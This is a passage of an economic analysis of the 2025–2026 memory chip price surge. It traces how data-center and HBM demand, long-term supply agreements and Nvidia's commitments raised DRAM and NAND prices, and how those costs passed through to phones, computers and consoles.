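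That demand came mostly from data centers. Micron's revenue from data-center storage passed $1 billion in the quarter to November 2025 and $5 billion in the quarter to May 2026, and was nearly $10 billion in the quarter to early September. The September figure was more than ten times that of a year earlier and over two-thirds of Micron's NAND revenue, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

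AI systems use SSDs as a third layer of memory. When a long session no longer fits in HBM or DRAM, the server can write the context to an SSD and read it back, which is slower than using HBM or DRAM but faster than computing the context again. Data centers also have to store training data and AI-generated material.

Companies used to keep most of their cold data, which they rarely need, on large hard drives because these are cheaper per gigabyte than SSDs. Hard drives also ran short in 2025. TrendForce reported in September that waits for the largest models had grown from weeks to more than a year. Cloud companies turned to SSDs built with QLC flash, a dense and relatively cheap type that stores four bits in each cell. By November the supply of QLC had become much tighter, according to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, which cited demand for high-capacity business drives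 and cold storage. Micron now offers SSDs of up to 245 terabytes for this work. The hard-drive shortage has therefore helped to raise the price of the flash used in phones.

Manufacturers neglected consumer flash as they had DDR4. DRAMeXchange's *NAND Flash Wafer Supply Tightens Further* (2025) reported that they were concentrating on expensive drives for businesses and quickly phasing out older production lines, and that contract prices of some NAND wafers rose by more than 60% in November 2025 alone. In a forecast reprinted by I-Connect007, TrendForce predicted that prices of business SSDs would rise by a record 53% to 58% in the first quarter of 2026, partly because buyers were stockpiling.

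### Prices up to October 2026

The most widely quoted contract prices for individual chips, in dollars, were as follows in the autumn:

| Chip | September 2026 | October 2026 | October price per gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, 16 gigabits | about 50 | about 52 | 3.25 |
| DDR4, 8 gigabits | 26 | 27.50 | 3.44 |
| NAND flash (MLC), 128 gigabits | 30.61 | 30.61 | 0.24 |

The DDR5 figures come from 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), a Chinese news report. It puts September's price at $50, while TechRadar cites $48, so trackers differ slightly. In October, DDR5 set a record price for the tenth month in a row, and DDR4 rose for the nineteenth. TrendForce expected another small rise in November, according to 财联社.

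Makers are moving production lines to newer types of flash, which is shrinking the supply of the flash chip in the table, but its price has been flat because customers are struggling to pay. SLC, a more durable kind of flash used in cars, factories and satellites, rose 5% to 10% in October.

Spot prices have at times been far higher than contract prices. In February 2026 a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module cost $820 to $950 under contract and $2,200 to $2,500 on the spot market, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). The contract price had risen by about 80% to 120% in a quarter. A 128-gigabyte module cost $2,100 to $2,400 under contract and $4,200 to $4,300 on the spot market, a proportionally smaller gap. A small firm without a contract therefore paid at least about twice as much for the same module as a large firm with one.

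Micron's results show how the pace has changed. They also separate price from volume, which most published figures don't:

| Micron quarter | DRAM price | DRAM bits shipped | NAND price | NAND bits shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | up about 20% | up slightly | up about 15% | up 5–9% |
| March–May 2026 | up just over 60% | up 1–3% | up about 85% | up about 5% |
| June–early September 2026 | up 17–19% | up about 5% | up about 30% | up about 10% |

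Counterpoint put industry revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.69 times its level a year earlier, a rise of 369%. TechRadar reports this alongside a rise of about 4% in shipments, but Counterpoint's analyst seems to have meant growth over a single quarter. Revenue rose by about 25% from the second quarter to the third, so 4% more bits would mean that prices rose by about 20%, close to Micron's experience. If shipments grew by about 22% over the year, in line with Micron's estimate for 2026, the average price per bit was about 3.8 times its level a year earlier, compared with about 4.5 times if the 4% figure covers the whole year.

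A company's average price also rises when it ships more HBM4 and fewer cheap phone chips, even if no single price goes up. Evertiq notes that growing HBM4 shipments raised Samsung's average in the third quarter. But this effect can't explain much of the rise, because the price of the same 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose more than the average did, from $8.70 to $48 in eleven months. The average for all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, well below the roughly $3 that the benchmark chips cost. That average includes HBM sold at prices agreed in 2025 and ordinary DRAM sold under price ceilings, so it understates what buyers without such terms pay. It was still nearly double the peak of about $1 that server modules reached in 2018, during the previous boom.

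TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases total 8% to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027. These forecasts deserve some caution. Twelve days earlier, TrendForce had said that DRAM price increases should gain momentum in the first quarter of 2027, and it had raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55% to 60% to 90% to 95%.

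### HBM or servers

HBM's direct part in the price rise is small, although most explanations of the shortage start with it. Micron estimated the HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025, or roughly $9 billion a quarter. SK Hynix, the largest seller, earned 40% of its $13.7 billion of DRAM revenue from HBM in the third quarter of that year, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix tops DRAM market for three consecutive quarters* (2025). That is about $5.5 billion, which is consistent with Micron's estimate. HBM revenue then nearly doubled, adding about $9 billion a quarter, while total DRAM revenue grew by $151 billion a quarter. About 94% of the extra money was therefore spent on ordinary DRAM.

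HBM also raises the price of ordinary DRAM by using wafers that could have made it, and this indirect effect is larger. If HBM sold for about the average price of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, it made up 9% of all bits and used about 23% of the wafers. At the same HBM price, it would have used about 15% a year earlier. These shares are guesses because HBM's average price isn't public, but they suggest that ordinary DRAM's share of wafers shrank by about a tenth, close to the 11% in the worked example.

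With an elasticity of 0.3, the shift to HBM alone would have raised the price of the DDR5 chip from $8.70 to about $13. For the price to reach $48, demand for ordinary DRAM must also have outgrown the improvement in factory output by almost half. That growth in demand alone would have raised the price to about $32. HBM therefore accounts for about $4 of the $39 rise if it is counted first and about $16 if it is counted second, because the same loss of supply adds more dollars when the price is already high. In either order, demand for ordinary DRAM accounts for more of the rise. The extra demand includes stockpiling as well as memory for servers in use, but it can't have come from phones and PCs, whose sales fell.

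The timing also points to servers as the main cause. In May 2024 TrendForce predicted that HBM would take 35% of the wafers on memory makers' advanced production lines by the end of that year. In December 2024 it was still predicting that DRAM contract prices would fall across the board in early 2025. Both predictions come from headlines that appear beside I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. So HBM was already using a good deal of capacity while ordinary memory was getting cheaper. Spot prices started to soar in May 2025, according to Hutcheson, but the largest rises in contract prices came after cloud companies extended their orders to general-purpose servers late that year. HBM made those rises larger by using up spare capacity that would otherwise have met some of the demand.

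Ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026 while HBM became cheaper than a year before, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. This seems to support the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Makers and customers agree on HBM prices many months in advance, so those prices would have lagged behind even if HBM had been the scarcer product. Micron, for example, had settled its HBM prices and volumes for all of 2026 by December 2025.

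Because of this lag, a wafer of DDR5 at October's prices brings in more money than a wafer of HBM4, even before counting the extra cost of stacking. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. HBM takes three times as much wafer, so that equals $1 to $1.83 per gigabit of ordinary DRAM, and the DDR5 benchmark chip already costs $3.25 per gigabit. Rojas's explanation that makers chose HBM for its higher margins was true in 2024 but is now out of date. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) had already reported in November 2025 that the margins were converging and that this was affecting some makers' decisions on HBM orders.

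The makers continue to produce HBM partly because they have promised to. Micron has already agreed the terms for most of its 2027 HBM supply, at much higher prices that, as 龙 reports, narrow the gap with ordinary DRAM. A large maker also has an incentive not to move wafers back to ordinary memory, since making more ordinary chips would lower the price of every one it sells. Contracts and market power would both keep HBM lines running, and output figures don't show how much each contributes. Micron expects demand for HBM to grow faster than demand for other DRAM until 2028, so HBM's share of wafers will probably keep rising even though ordinary memory now pays better.

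## How advance purchases by Nvidia and other large buyers affect everyone else

Since 2025, memory makers have moved their largest customers from monthly or quarterly contracts to long-term agreements, usually lasting three to five years. In a shortage, buyers with an agreement get their memory, and everyone else competes for what is left.

### What the agreements contain

Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, report that makers are reserving 50% to 70% of their output for their 5 to 16 largest customers. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, gives the same upper figure and says the buyers are mostly AI companies and cloud providers. The 70% is partly a plan, though, and the companies are at different stages:

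| Company | Product | Share under long-term agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Total capacity | Plans 60–70% |
| Micron | DRAM | 20% signed |
| Micron | NAND flash | About a third signed |
| SanDisk | NAND flash | 50% of 2027 output, 67% of 2028 output |
| Kioxia | NAND flash | Aims for 50% of 2028 output |

Micron expects at least half of its revenue to come from advance purchase agreements once it has finished signing them. Western Digital, which makes hard drives, has one agreement that runs to 2029 and is negotiating others for 2029 to 2031.

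Buyers promise to purchase the volume reserved for them, and some put up money in advance. By June 2026 Micron's customers had committed $22 billion to lock in supply, and its large data-center customers were helping to pay for capacity, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That is only about half of Micron's sales in one quarter that spring. If $22 billion is all those customers stand to lose, some might abandon their agreements in a slump rather than keep paying a high price for years.

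Data-center operators have been the first to sign multi-year memory contracts. Samsung has finished agreements with its five largest data-center customers and is close to signing five more. It plans to keep 30% to 40% of its capacity for customers without multi-year contracts, which it says will be enough. Micron says its agreements will cover customers in all its markets, so a large phone maker can presumably get one. A small laptop brand probably can't, because it can't promise to buy enough memory or pay for it years ahead.

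### Who is left on the open market

Suppose memory makers produce 100 units, 70 of them under contract. If the contract buyers take 10 more units and total output stays the same, the open market shrinks from 30 units to 20. With the elasticity of 0.3 used earlier, the open-market price rises to 3.9 times its old level, since (30/20)^(1/0.3) ≈ 3.9.

If all 100 units had been on the open market, the same 10 units would have come out of everybody's supply. The other buyers would have had 90 units between them, and the price would have risen to only 1.4 times its old level. The more memory is under contract, the harder the same loss hits everyone else:

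| Share under contract | Open market before | Open market after | Open-market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 80 | 70 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 2.1 times |
| 70% | 30 | 20 | 3.9 times |

The open-market price jumps because a contract buyer with a capped price has little reason to use less memory. A cloud company that pays the old price won't redesign its servers to save a few modules, so laptop makers and other open-market buyers have to make all the cuts in memory use. The cloud company would be more careful if it could resell its memory at the open-market price, because every module it used would be one it could have sold.

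Memory makers can take in more money under this arrangement. In the example with 70% under contract, they sell 80 units at the old price of 1 and 20 units at 3.9, for a total of 157, compared with 142 if everyone had paid 1.4.

The example exaggerates the present situation. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings cover nearly half of memory purchases, so the 50% row is closer to the truth than the 70% row. Contract buyers also pay more than they used to, because a ceiling limits price increases but doesn't prevent them. But the direction is right, since in February 2026 a server module cost about two to three times as much on the spot market as under contract.

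Burke and colleagues worry most about later years, because they think memory makers want to eliminate the gluts that have always given consumers cheap upgrades. Samsung says it wants more stable business. In a glut, a maker that has already sold most of its output has less need to cut prices to fill its factories. However, buyers who had reserved too much would want to renegotiate their contracts or sell the surplus, which would push prices down again. Nobody has tested agreements of this size in a slump.

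### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, as Shilov and Schilling report in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. A year earlier, they were $50.3 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*. The last column of the table below compares them with what Nvidia spent on the products it sold in each quarter.

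| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Cost of goods sold in the quarter | Commitments divided by quarterly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29 billion | 13.4 |

Tom's Hardware describes a rise of nearly $250 billion in a single quarter. The largest quarterly rise in Nvidia's own figures is $160 billion, in the quarter to July.

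That rise came "primarily" from memory, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. If that means more than half, Nvidia's commitments to buy memory grew by at least $80 billion in three months. The Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) attributes the rise to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Some of the increase must come from higher prices, since each gigabyte now costs several times what it did in 2025, so the volume of memory has grown much less than its dollar value.

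The rest of the money goes to the other companies that help build Nvidia's products. In a November press release, Nvidia named TSMC for wafers and packaging, Amkor and SPIL for more packaging, and Foxconn for assembly. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the circuit board beneath it. Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level in the third quarter of 2028. Such an agreement adds capacity that might not otherwise exist, while a contract for this year's memory only affects who gets the existing supply.

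Of the $279 billion in purchases Nvidia had committed to in July, $267 billion falls due by January 2029. Nvidia can use that much if its forecasts hold. If sales grow 75% in the next fiscal year at the margin it expects, the products it sells that year will cost it about $200 billion, compared with the $87 billion it had committed for that year as of July. If sales instead stay at the level Nvidia expects for the current quarter, it will need only about $330 billion of parts by January 2029, less than the $390 billion it has now promised to buy. Nvidia therefore needs some sales growth to use everything it has promised to buy, but less than it has forecast.

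### Whether fewer AI chips would mean cheaper laptops

If Nvidia withheld AI chips, it would hurt AI companies but help people shopping for a computer, because Nvidia would need less memory and the memory makers could use the wafers for something else. By the earlier estimates, each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack, with its share of the CPUs' memory, takes as much memory wafer as about 100 laptops. Withholding 100,000 of these GPUs would therefore free enough wafer for the memory of about 10 million laptops. This means that critics who blame Nvidia both for keeping AI chips scarce and for making laptops expensive are making conflicting complaints.

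How much it would help depends on how much memory Nvidia buys, which the company doesn't publish. Its data-center revenue in the quarter to October implies that it sold about 1.4 million GPUs, using the revenue per GPU estimated earlier. Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin GPUs have 288 gigabytes of HBM each, so those GPUs held a little over a third of the quarter's HBM. That probably understates Nvidia's share of purchases, because it buys memory months before it ships a rack and its sales are growing. Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia has over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity also suggests a higher share. Half of all HBM is a reasonable middle figure.

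HBM used roughly 23% of DRAM wafers in that quarter, so Nvidia's half of the HBM accounts for about 11%. The ordinary DRAM beside its CPUs adds about 4%, bringing Nvidia's total to around 15% of the world's DRAM wafers, with a plausible range of 10% to 20%. That share will grow as Vera Rubin, which has more ordinary memory, replaces Blackwell.

These shares allow a rough calculation of what ordinary memory would cost if Nvidia sold less. The calculation uses the same elasticity of 0.3 and assumes that memory makers could immediately move HBM wafers back to ordinary DRAM, which would really take months.

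| Change | DRAM wafers freed | Price of ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells 10% fewer AI chips | 1.5% | 7% lower |
| Nvidia sells none, and rivals' chips use four-fifths of the memory | 3% | 13% lower |
| Nvidia sells none, and nobody replaces them | 15% | 47% lower |

Even in the last case, the benchmark DDR5 chip would cost about $27, three times its price in October 2025.

The middle case is more realistic than the last one. Google, Amazon and AMD also need HBM from the same memory makers for their AI chips, and they could make more of those chips if Nvidia ordered less from TSMC. On the August call where Nvidia gave its forecasts, the analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are designing chips too. Rival chips might even need more memory, since a chip that does half as much work with the same amount of HBM needs twice as much HBM for the same job. Rivals would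 replace Nvidia's demand mostly in future orders. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026) describes a custom version of HBM that Nvidia has introduced, and stacks already built to that design would probably be hard to use elsewhere.

Customer financing could have the opposite effect from withholding, by creating orders for chips and therefore for memory. Kress expects roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business next year to come from AI labs that the company supports with its balance sheet. She also expects demand to exceed supply, in which case other customers would buy the chips if the labs couldn't. Financing therefore raises memory prices only if Nvidia would otherwise have unsold chips.

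Nvidia would be partly to blame for both shortages if it bought memory for chips that then went unsold, because neither laptop makers nor AI companies could use that memory. If a tenth of Nvidia's memory were wasted this way, ordinary DRAM would cost about 7% more than it otherwise would.

This has happened on a small scale. In 2025 the US government began to require export licenses for the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and parts it had promised to buy, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, an anonymous summary of one of its filings. The license requirement was a surprise from outside the company, and it came before ordinary memory ran short.

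Nvidia's inventory doesn't suggest that the problem has grown since then. It rose from $19.8 billion in October 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026, but sales rose just as fast, and on both dates it equaled about 1.3 quarters' cost of goods. These figures exclude memory that Nvidia has ordered but not received, so they don't rule out the surplus that Huang reportedly complained about in August. The racks that Amazon is storing until it has electricity are a clearer case. They have been sold, so they aren't in Nvidia's inventory, but their memory is still unavailable to laptop makers.

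### OpenAI's deals of 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, roughly 40% of world output. This was the largest advance purchase announced, but it may never have happened at that size, because letters of intent usually don't oblige anyone to buy.

OpenAI can't have taken anything close to 40% of the world's DRAM, which would cost about $77 billion a quarter at the prices of the third quarter of 2026. Kress told investors in August that the leading AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets could support.

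Much of OpenAI's demand now reaches the memory makers through Nvidia. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030. In Vera Rubin racks, that would be about 4.2 million GPUs, and their memory would take a little under half of the world's DRAM output for one quarter. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, it is about 3% of output. OpenAI will also need memory for other chips, including its own, but that is unlikely to bring the total anywhere near 40%. It is unclear whether the letters led to firm orders for smaller amounts.

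The announcement may still have raised prices by frightening other buyers. Suppose every buyer of ordinary memory decided to add one month's supply to its stock within a quarter. Demand in that quarter would rise by a third, and with an elasticity of 0.3 the price would rise to 2.6 times its old level. The timing fits, since contract prices began rising sharply that autumn, but cloud companies were also extending their orders to ordinary servers then. Buyers who stock up in one quarter can also buy less in the next, so panic could explain a jump in late 2025 but not why prices were still rising a year later.

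### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain when an input becomes more expensive if its competitors' costs rise more, even if those competitors stay in business. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose Nvidia and a smaller rival each put memory costing 20 into every chip, and Nvidia then reserves so much memory that the open-market price doubles. The rival has no contract, so it pays 40. Nvidia pays the higher price for only part of its memory, so its average cost rises to 25. If the rival's higher costs let Nvidia charge 10 more per chip, Nvidia gains 5 on each one.

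Tom's Hardware claims that Nvidia's buying leaves rivals short of capacity, which is easy to believe for a startup with a promising chip design but no memory contract. The largest rivals are better protected. AMD is shipping complete racks, and Samsung's five largest data-center customers have their own agreements and probably include cloud companies that design AI chips.

Nvidia's pricing is consistent with the theory. Kress forecast in August that the gross margin would settle at 72% to 73% in the next fiscal year, down from 75%, as memory costs rose and price increases took effect. Nvidia can still earn more on each product, because a slightly lower percentage of a much higher price can be more money. For example, if a product's cost rose from $25 to $35 and its margin fell from 75% to 72.5%, its price would rise from $100 to $127 and Nvidia's profit from $75 to $92. The price would have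 risen by more than the cost, as Salop and Scheffman's strategy requires. But any seller with strong demand might do the same, regardless of who caused the memory shortage.

Proving the strategy would require evidence that Nvidia bought memory to keep it from others. A company doing that would buy more than it could use. Huang reportedly complained about having too many wafers and too much memory, which sounds like overbuying, but the fact that he complained suggests a forecasting mistake. Nvidia also said that month that it was short of supply, which would be odd if it had cornered the market. Nvidia's internal reasons for the size of its orders, or testimony from rivals whose suppliers turned them away, would be much better evidence than anything public so far.

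The theory may fit the cloud companies better than Nvidia. Their rivals include every business that runs its own servers, and many of those businesses buy memory without a long-term agreement. Burke and colleagues write that smaller firms can no longer afford to upgrade their servers and have to rent from the cloud. They also write that Amazon has publicly said rising hardware costs will lead more customers to consider its cloud services. Amazon may have signed its memory contracts only to protect its own supply, but it still gains customers from the shortage.

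## From chip prices to the prices of phones, computers and consoles

Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that reaches the buyer's price. If a phone costs $50 more to make and its price rises by $40, the pass-through is 80%. Pass-through depends partly on how much competition the maker faces. Makers can also respond without changing the price, for example by putting less memory in the same phone.

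### How much of a cost increase makers pass on

In the earlier example, buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q. Suppose the cost of making a unit rises from 20 to 30, and the makers have all the capacity they need.

| Sellers | Price when cost is 20 | Price when cost is 30 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing firms | 20 | 30 | 100% |
| Ten equal rivals | 27.3 | 36.4 | 91% |
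| Three equal rivals | 40 | 47.5 | 75% |
| Monopolist | 60 | 65 | 50% |

Competing firms already sell at cost, so they have no profit to absorb a cost increase and must pass on all of it. The monopolist earns more by absorbing half, because raising its price by the full 10 would lose it too many sales. With n equal rivals, the price is (100 + n × cost) / (n + 1), so they pass on n/(n + 1) of any cost increase. A maker that passes on its whole cost increase may therefore have less market power than one that absorbs half.

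The 50% pass-through depends on the example's straight-line demand. If the elasticity of demand is 4 at every price, a monopolist following the markup rule charges four-thirds of its cost, so a $30 cost increase raises its price by $40. Shops that add a fixed percentage to what they pay also raise their prices by more than their costs rise.

Those rates apply when every maker's costs rise together. Suppose one of the three rivals has a long-term agreement that keeps its cost at 20 while the other two pay 30. The price rises to 45. The maker with the agreement sells 25 units instead of 20, and its profit rises from 400 to 625, while each of the others' profits falls from 400 to 225. IDC, a market research firm, expected the largest makers to gain market share in 2026, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*.

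Pass-through also helps explain why the elasticity of demand for memory is probably low. Suppose memory makes up 10% of a phone's price, the maker passes on every extra dollar, and a 1% rise in the phone's price cuts sales by 2%. A 1% rise in the price of memory then adds 0.1% to the phone's price and cuts sales by 0.2%. The elasticity of demand for phone memory would therefore be 0.2, close to the 0.3 assumed earlier for all ordinary DRAM.

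### A cheap phone and an expensive one

This example uses two hypothetical phones whose memory, including storage, quadruples in price. That is close to the actual increase. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, IDC's August forecast (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), put the rise in DRAM and NAND costs at over 300% in a year.

| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
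| Cost to make, before | $120 | $500 |
| Memory, before | $18 | $50 |
| Memory, after | $72 | $200 |
| Cost to make, after | $174 | $650 |
| Increase in cost | $54, or 45% | $150, or 30% |

The percentage increase in a phone's cost is memory's share of that cost multiplied by the percentage rise in memory's price. Memory was 15% of the cheap phone's cost and 10% of the expensive one's, and its price rose 300%, which gives increases of 45% and 30%.

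Profit margins make the difference larger. If the maker was selling the cheap phone for $140 and the expensive one for $800, at those prices it now loses $34 on each cheap phone and still makes $150 on each expensive one. To break even on the cheap phone, it has to pass on at least 63% of the cost increase, but it could leave the expensive phone's price unchanged. If it passes on everything, the cheap phone's price rises by 39% and the expensive one's by 19%. People who buy cheap phones are usually the least able to pay more.

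The cheap phone starts losing money at its old price once memory costs a little over twice what it did, while the expensive phone can stay at its old price until memory costs seven times as much.

Makers have been abandoning the cheapest phones. They shipped about 173 million phones priced under $100 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of these phones were almost 60% lower than a year earlier, according to Popal and colleagues. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had called this part of the market "permanently uneconomical".

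The loss of cheap phones may not be permanent, because it depends on the price of memory. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that in early December TrendForce thought two parts used in cheap phones, NAND storage and LPDDR4X (an older kind of low-power DRAM), could start getting cheaper in 2027, sooner than expected, partly because phone makers are cutting production. Lower prices would make a $150 phone easier to build, but a manufacturer would still have to decide to build one.

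### What makers do besides raising prices

A maker can effectively raise a device's price by reducing its memory and charging the same. IDC gives the example of a phone that had 12 gigabytes of working memory (DRAM) and 256 gigabytes of storage a year ago and now comes with 8 and 128 at the same price. At September's contract price of about $24 a gigabyte, leaving out four gigabytes of DRAM would save the maker nearly $100, not counting the savings on storage.

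Cancelling a model also hides the price increase. A shopper who used to buy the $90 version has to pay $150 for the next one up, even though no list price has changed.

Some makers accept thinner margins, at least for a while. iClarified's *iPhone 18 Pro Bill of Materials Jumps 38% as Memory Costs Dominate* (2026) reported in August that parts for the iPhone 18 Pro would cost about 38% more than its predecessor's, and that Apple might give up some margin to limit price rises. Charlton's *iPhone 18 Pro Starts at $1,199, Pro Max at $1,299* (2026) reports that Apple raised starting prices by $100 in September, to $1,199 for the Pro and $1,299 for the larger Pro Max. Many analysts had predicted a larger increase.

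Apple doesn't publish what its parts cost. If the old phone's parts cost between $400 and $600, a 38% increase is between $152 and $228, and $100 covers 44% to 66% of it. That is near the monopolist's 50% in the table. But one would expect a similar share from a company that had bought much of its memory early and expected to raise prices again later, so the figure is weak evidence about Apple's market power.

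Stockpiles of chips delay price increases for devices. Apple said in April that existing inventories had helped keep its gross margin above Wall Street's expectations, according to *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Apple held its prices until late June, although in principle cheap old stock shouldn't keep prices down, because a company has to replace each chip it uses at the new price.

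### Memory and storage in shops

People who build or upgrade their own computers buy memory almost directly, with only a module maker and a shop between them and the chip. Burke and colleagues, who run the hardware channel Gamers Nexus, averaged the prices of samples of product listings in September 2025 and September 2026:

| Product | Average price increase over the year |
|---|---|
| 32 GB DDR5 memory kit | 363% |
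| 32 GB DDR4 memory kit | 294% |
| 2 TB SSD with the older SATA connection | 183% |
| 2 TB SSD with the faster NVMe connection | 137% |

These are asking prices, and a sample of listings doesn't reflect how many people bought each product. A shop that asks a very high price for its last kit can raise the average even if nobody buys it. Burke and colleagues also make at least one mistake, saying that the price of a 4-terabyte Samsung 990 Pro drive rose 254%, from $390 in 2024 to $1,100, when that is a rise of 182%.

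The price increases for memory kits are close to the increases in the cost of their chips. A 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit contains 32 of the standard 16-gigabit chips. At contract prices, those chips cost about $278 in October 2025 and $1,536 in September 2026, an increase of $1,258. The kit's shop price rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400, according to Burke and colleagues. That increase of $1,060 to $1,160 is 84% to 92% of the increase in chip cost. In September 2026, the finished kit cost less than its chips would have cost a large buyer.

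Module makers and shops were probably still selling stock from earlier in the year, or had paid less than the benchmark. Either way, this kit's price gives no sign that shops were adding much to the increase themselves, and it suggests that shop prices had further to rise.

Buying a whole computer can be cheaper than upgrading one. In June, The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to 'insane' levels in US* (2026) reported that the price of some memory had risen from $100 to $300 in six months, and suggested that some customers would do better to replace their computers. Unlike a person buying one memory kit, large computer makers have contracts and stockpiles.

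### Computers and tablets

Apple's price rises of June 25, 2026 are among the clearest evidence of pass-through, because the products themselves didn't change. Apple said it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly". These are some of the US prices, from BNN Bloomberg and Xinhua's *Apple raises prices of some Macs, iPads amid surging memory chip costs* (2026):

| Product | Old price | New price | Increase |
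|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air, 512 GB | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| MacBook Pro, 1 TB | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| iPad Air, 128 GB | $599 | $749 | 25% |
| iPad Pro, 256 GB | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |

A MacBook Air has at least 16 gigabytes of memory. At benchmark contract prices, 16 gigabytes cost $314 more in September 2026 than in October 2025, and the computer's price rose by $200. Apple surely pays less than the benchmark, so the comparison can't show how much of its added cost it passed on, but higher memory prices could explain the whole increase.

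The price increases for the iPad Air and Apple's cheapest laptop, the Neo, are harder to explain by cost alone. Both started at $599, but the iPad Air went up by $150 and the Neo by $100. According to IDC, memory makes up a smaller share of a tablet's parts cost than of a PC's, so one would expect the Neo to go up more. Apple had launched the Neo only months earlier to win customers from cheap Windows laptops and Chromebooks, and may have passed on less of the added cost where buyers had more alternatives.

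Analysts told Reuters that Apple's rivals might have to raise prices more sharply, because Apple's ties to its suppliers had cushioned it. Investors seem to have agreed, at least about Dell, whose shares fell more than 8% that day, while Apple's fell nearly 5%.

Earlier in 2026, IDC forecast that the average price across the PC market would rise 18.3% that year. On December 2, it forecast a further 15.7% rise in 2027, according to Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Together, the two increases would make the average PC 37% more expensive in 2027 than in 2025. IDC now expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest total since 2005.

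Some cheap laptops were still on sale in early December. Gangwar mentions holiday deals on laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500, and IDC's advice to buy now. The eight memory chips in such a laptop would cost about $416 at October's contract price, leaving less than $84 for the processor, screen, battery, storage and other parts. The makers must have bought that memory earlier or on better terms, and they can't offer the same price once it runs out.

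### Consoles, cars and other devices

Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles worldwide on August 1, by $100 for 512-gigabyte models and $150 for 1-terabyte models, and said it would drop the 2-terabyte model. Sony raised the price of the PlayStation 5 twice within a year, and Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2. Console makers can't save money by removing RAM, because developers write games for a fixed design.

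Microsoft said its memory and storage costs had risen to more than 2.5 times their old level and that it expected them to double again by the fall of 2027. If the $100 price increase passed on exactly that first rise, the cost of the memory and storage in the cheaper console rose from about $67 to $167. Another doubling would add $167 more. Because each percentage rise applies to a higher cost, the largest dollar increases for shoppers can come after chip prices have started to rise more slowly.

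TrendForce expects a much smaller rise in DRAM contract prices in 2027, but both forecasts could be right. Microsoft's 2.5-fold increase is much smaller than the benchmark's, so it was probably still paying older contract prices. When those contracts ended, it would face a large rise even if market prices stayed flat.

Burke and colleagues also list price increases on several Amazon devices, including Echo speakers, Kindle readers, Fire TV sticks and eero routers. Like the cheap phone, these are cheap products that contain some memory.

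Higher memory prices should add much less to the price of a car. If a $30,000 car contained $100 of memory, a quadrupling of memory prices would add $300, or 1%. The carmakers that joined the appeal to the Trump administration in June had more reason to worry about shortages than prices, because a factory can't ship a car without the chips. Burke and colleagues quote a TechInsights executive in the New York Times making the same point about hospital scanners, that the price may go up or, worse, the machine "may not get made".

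### Phone shipments and the average price

IDC has revised its forecast for phones several times in 2026:

| Forecast made in | Shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Record fall | $523, up 14% |
| May | Down 13.9% | $550 |
| August | Down 16.7% | $581, up 27.6% |
| December | Down 14.0% | $586, up 28.7% |

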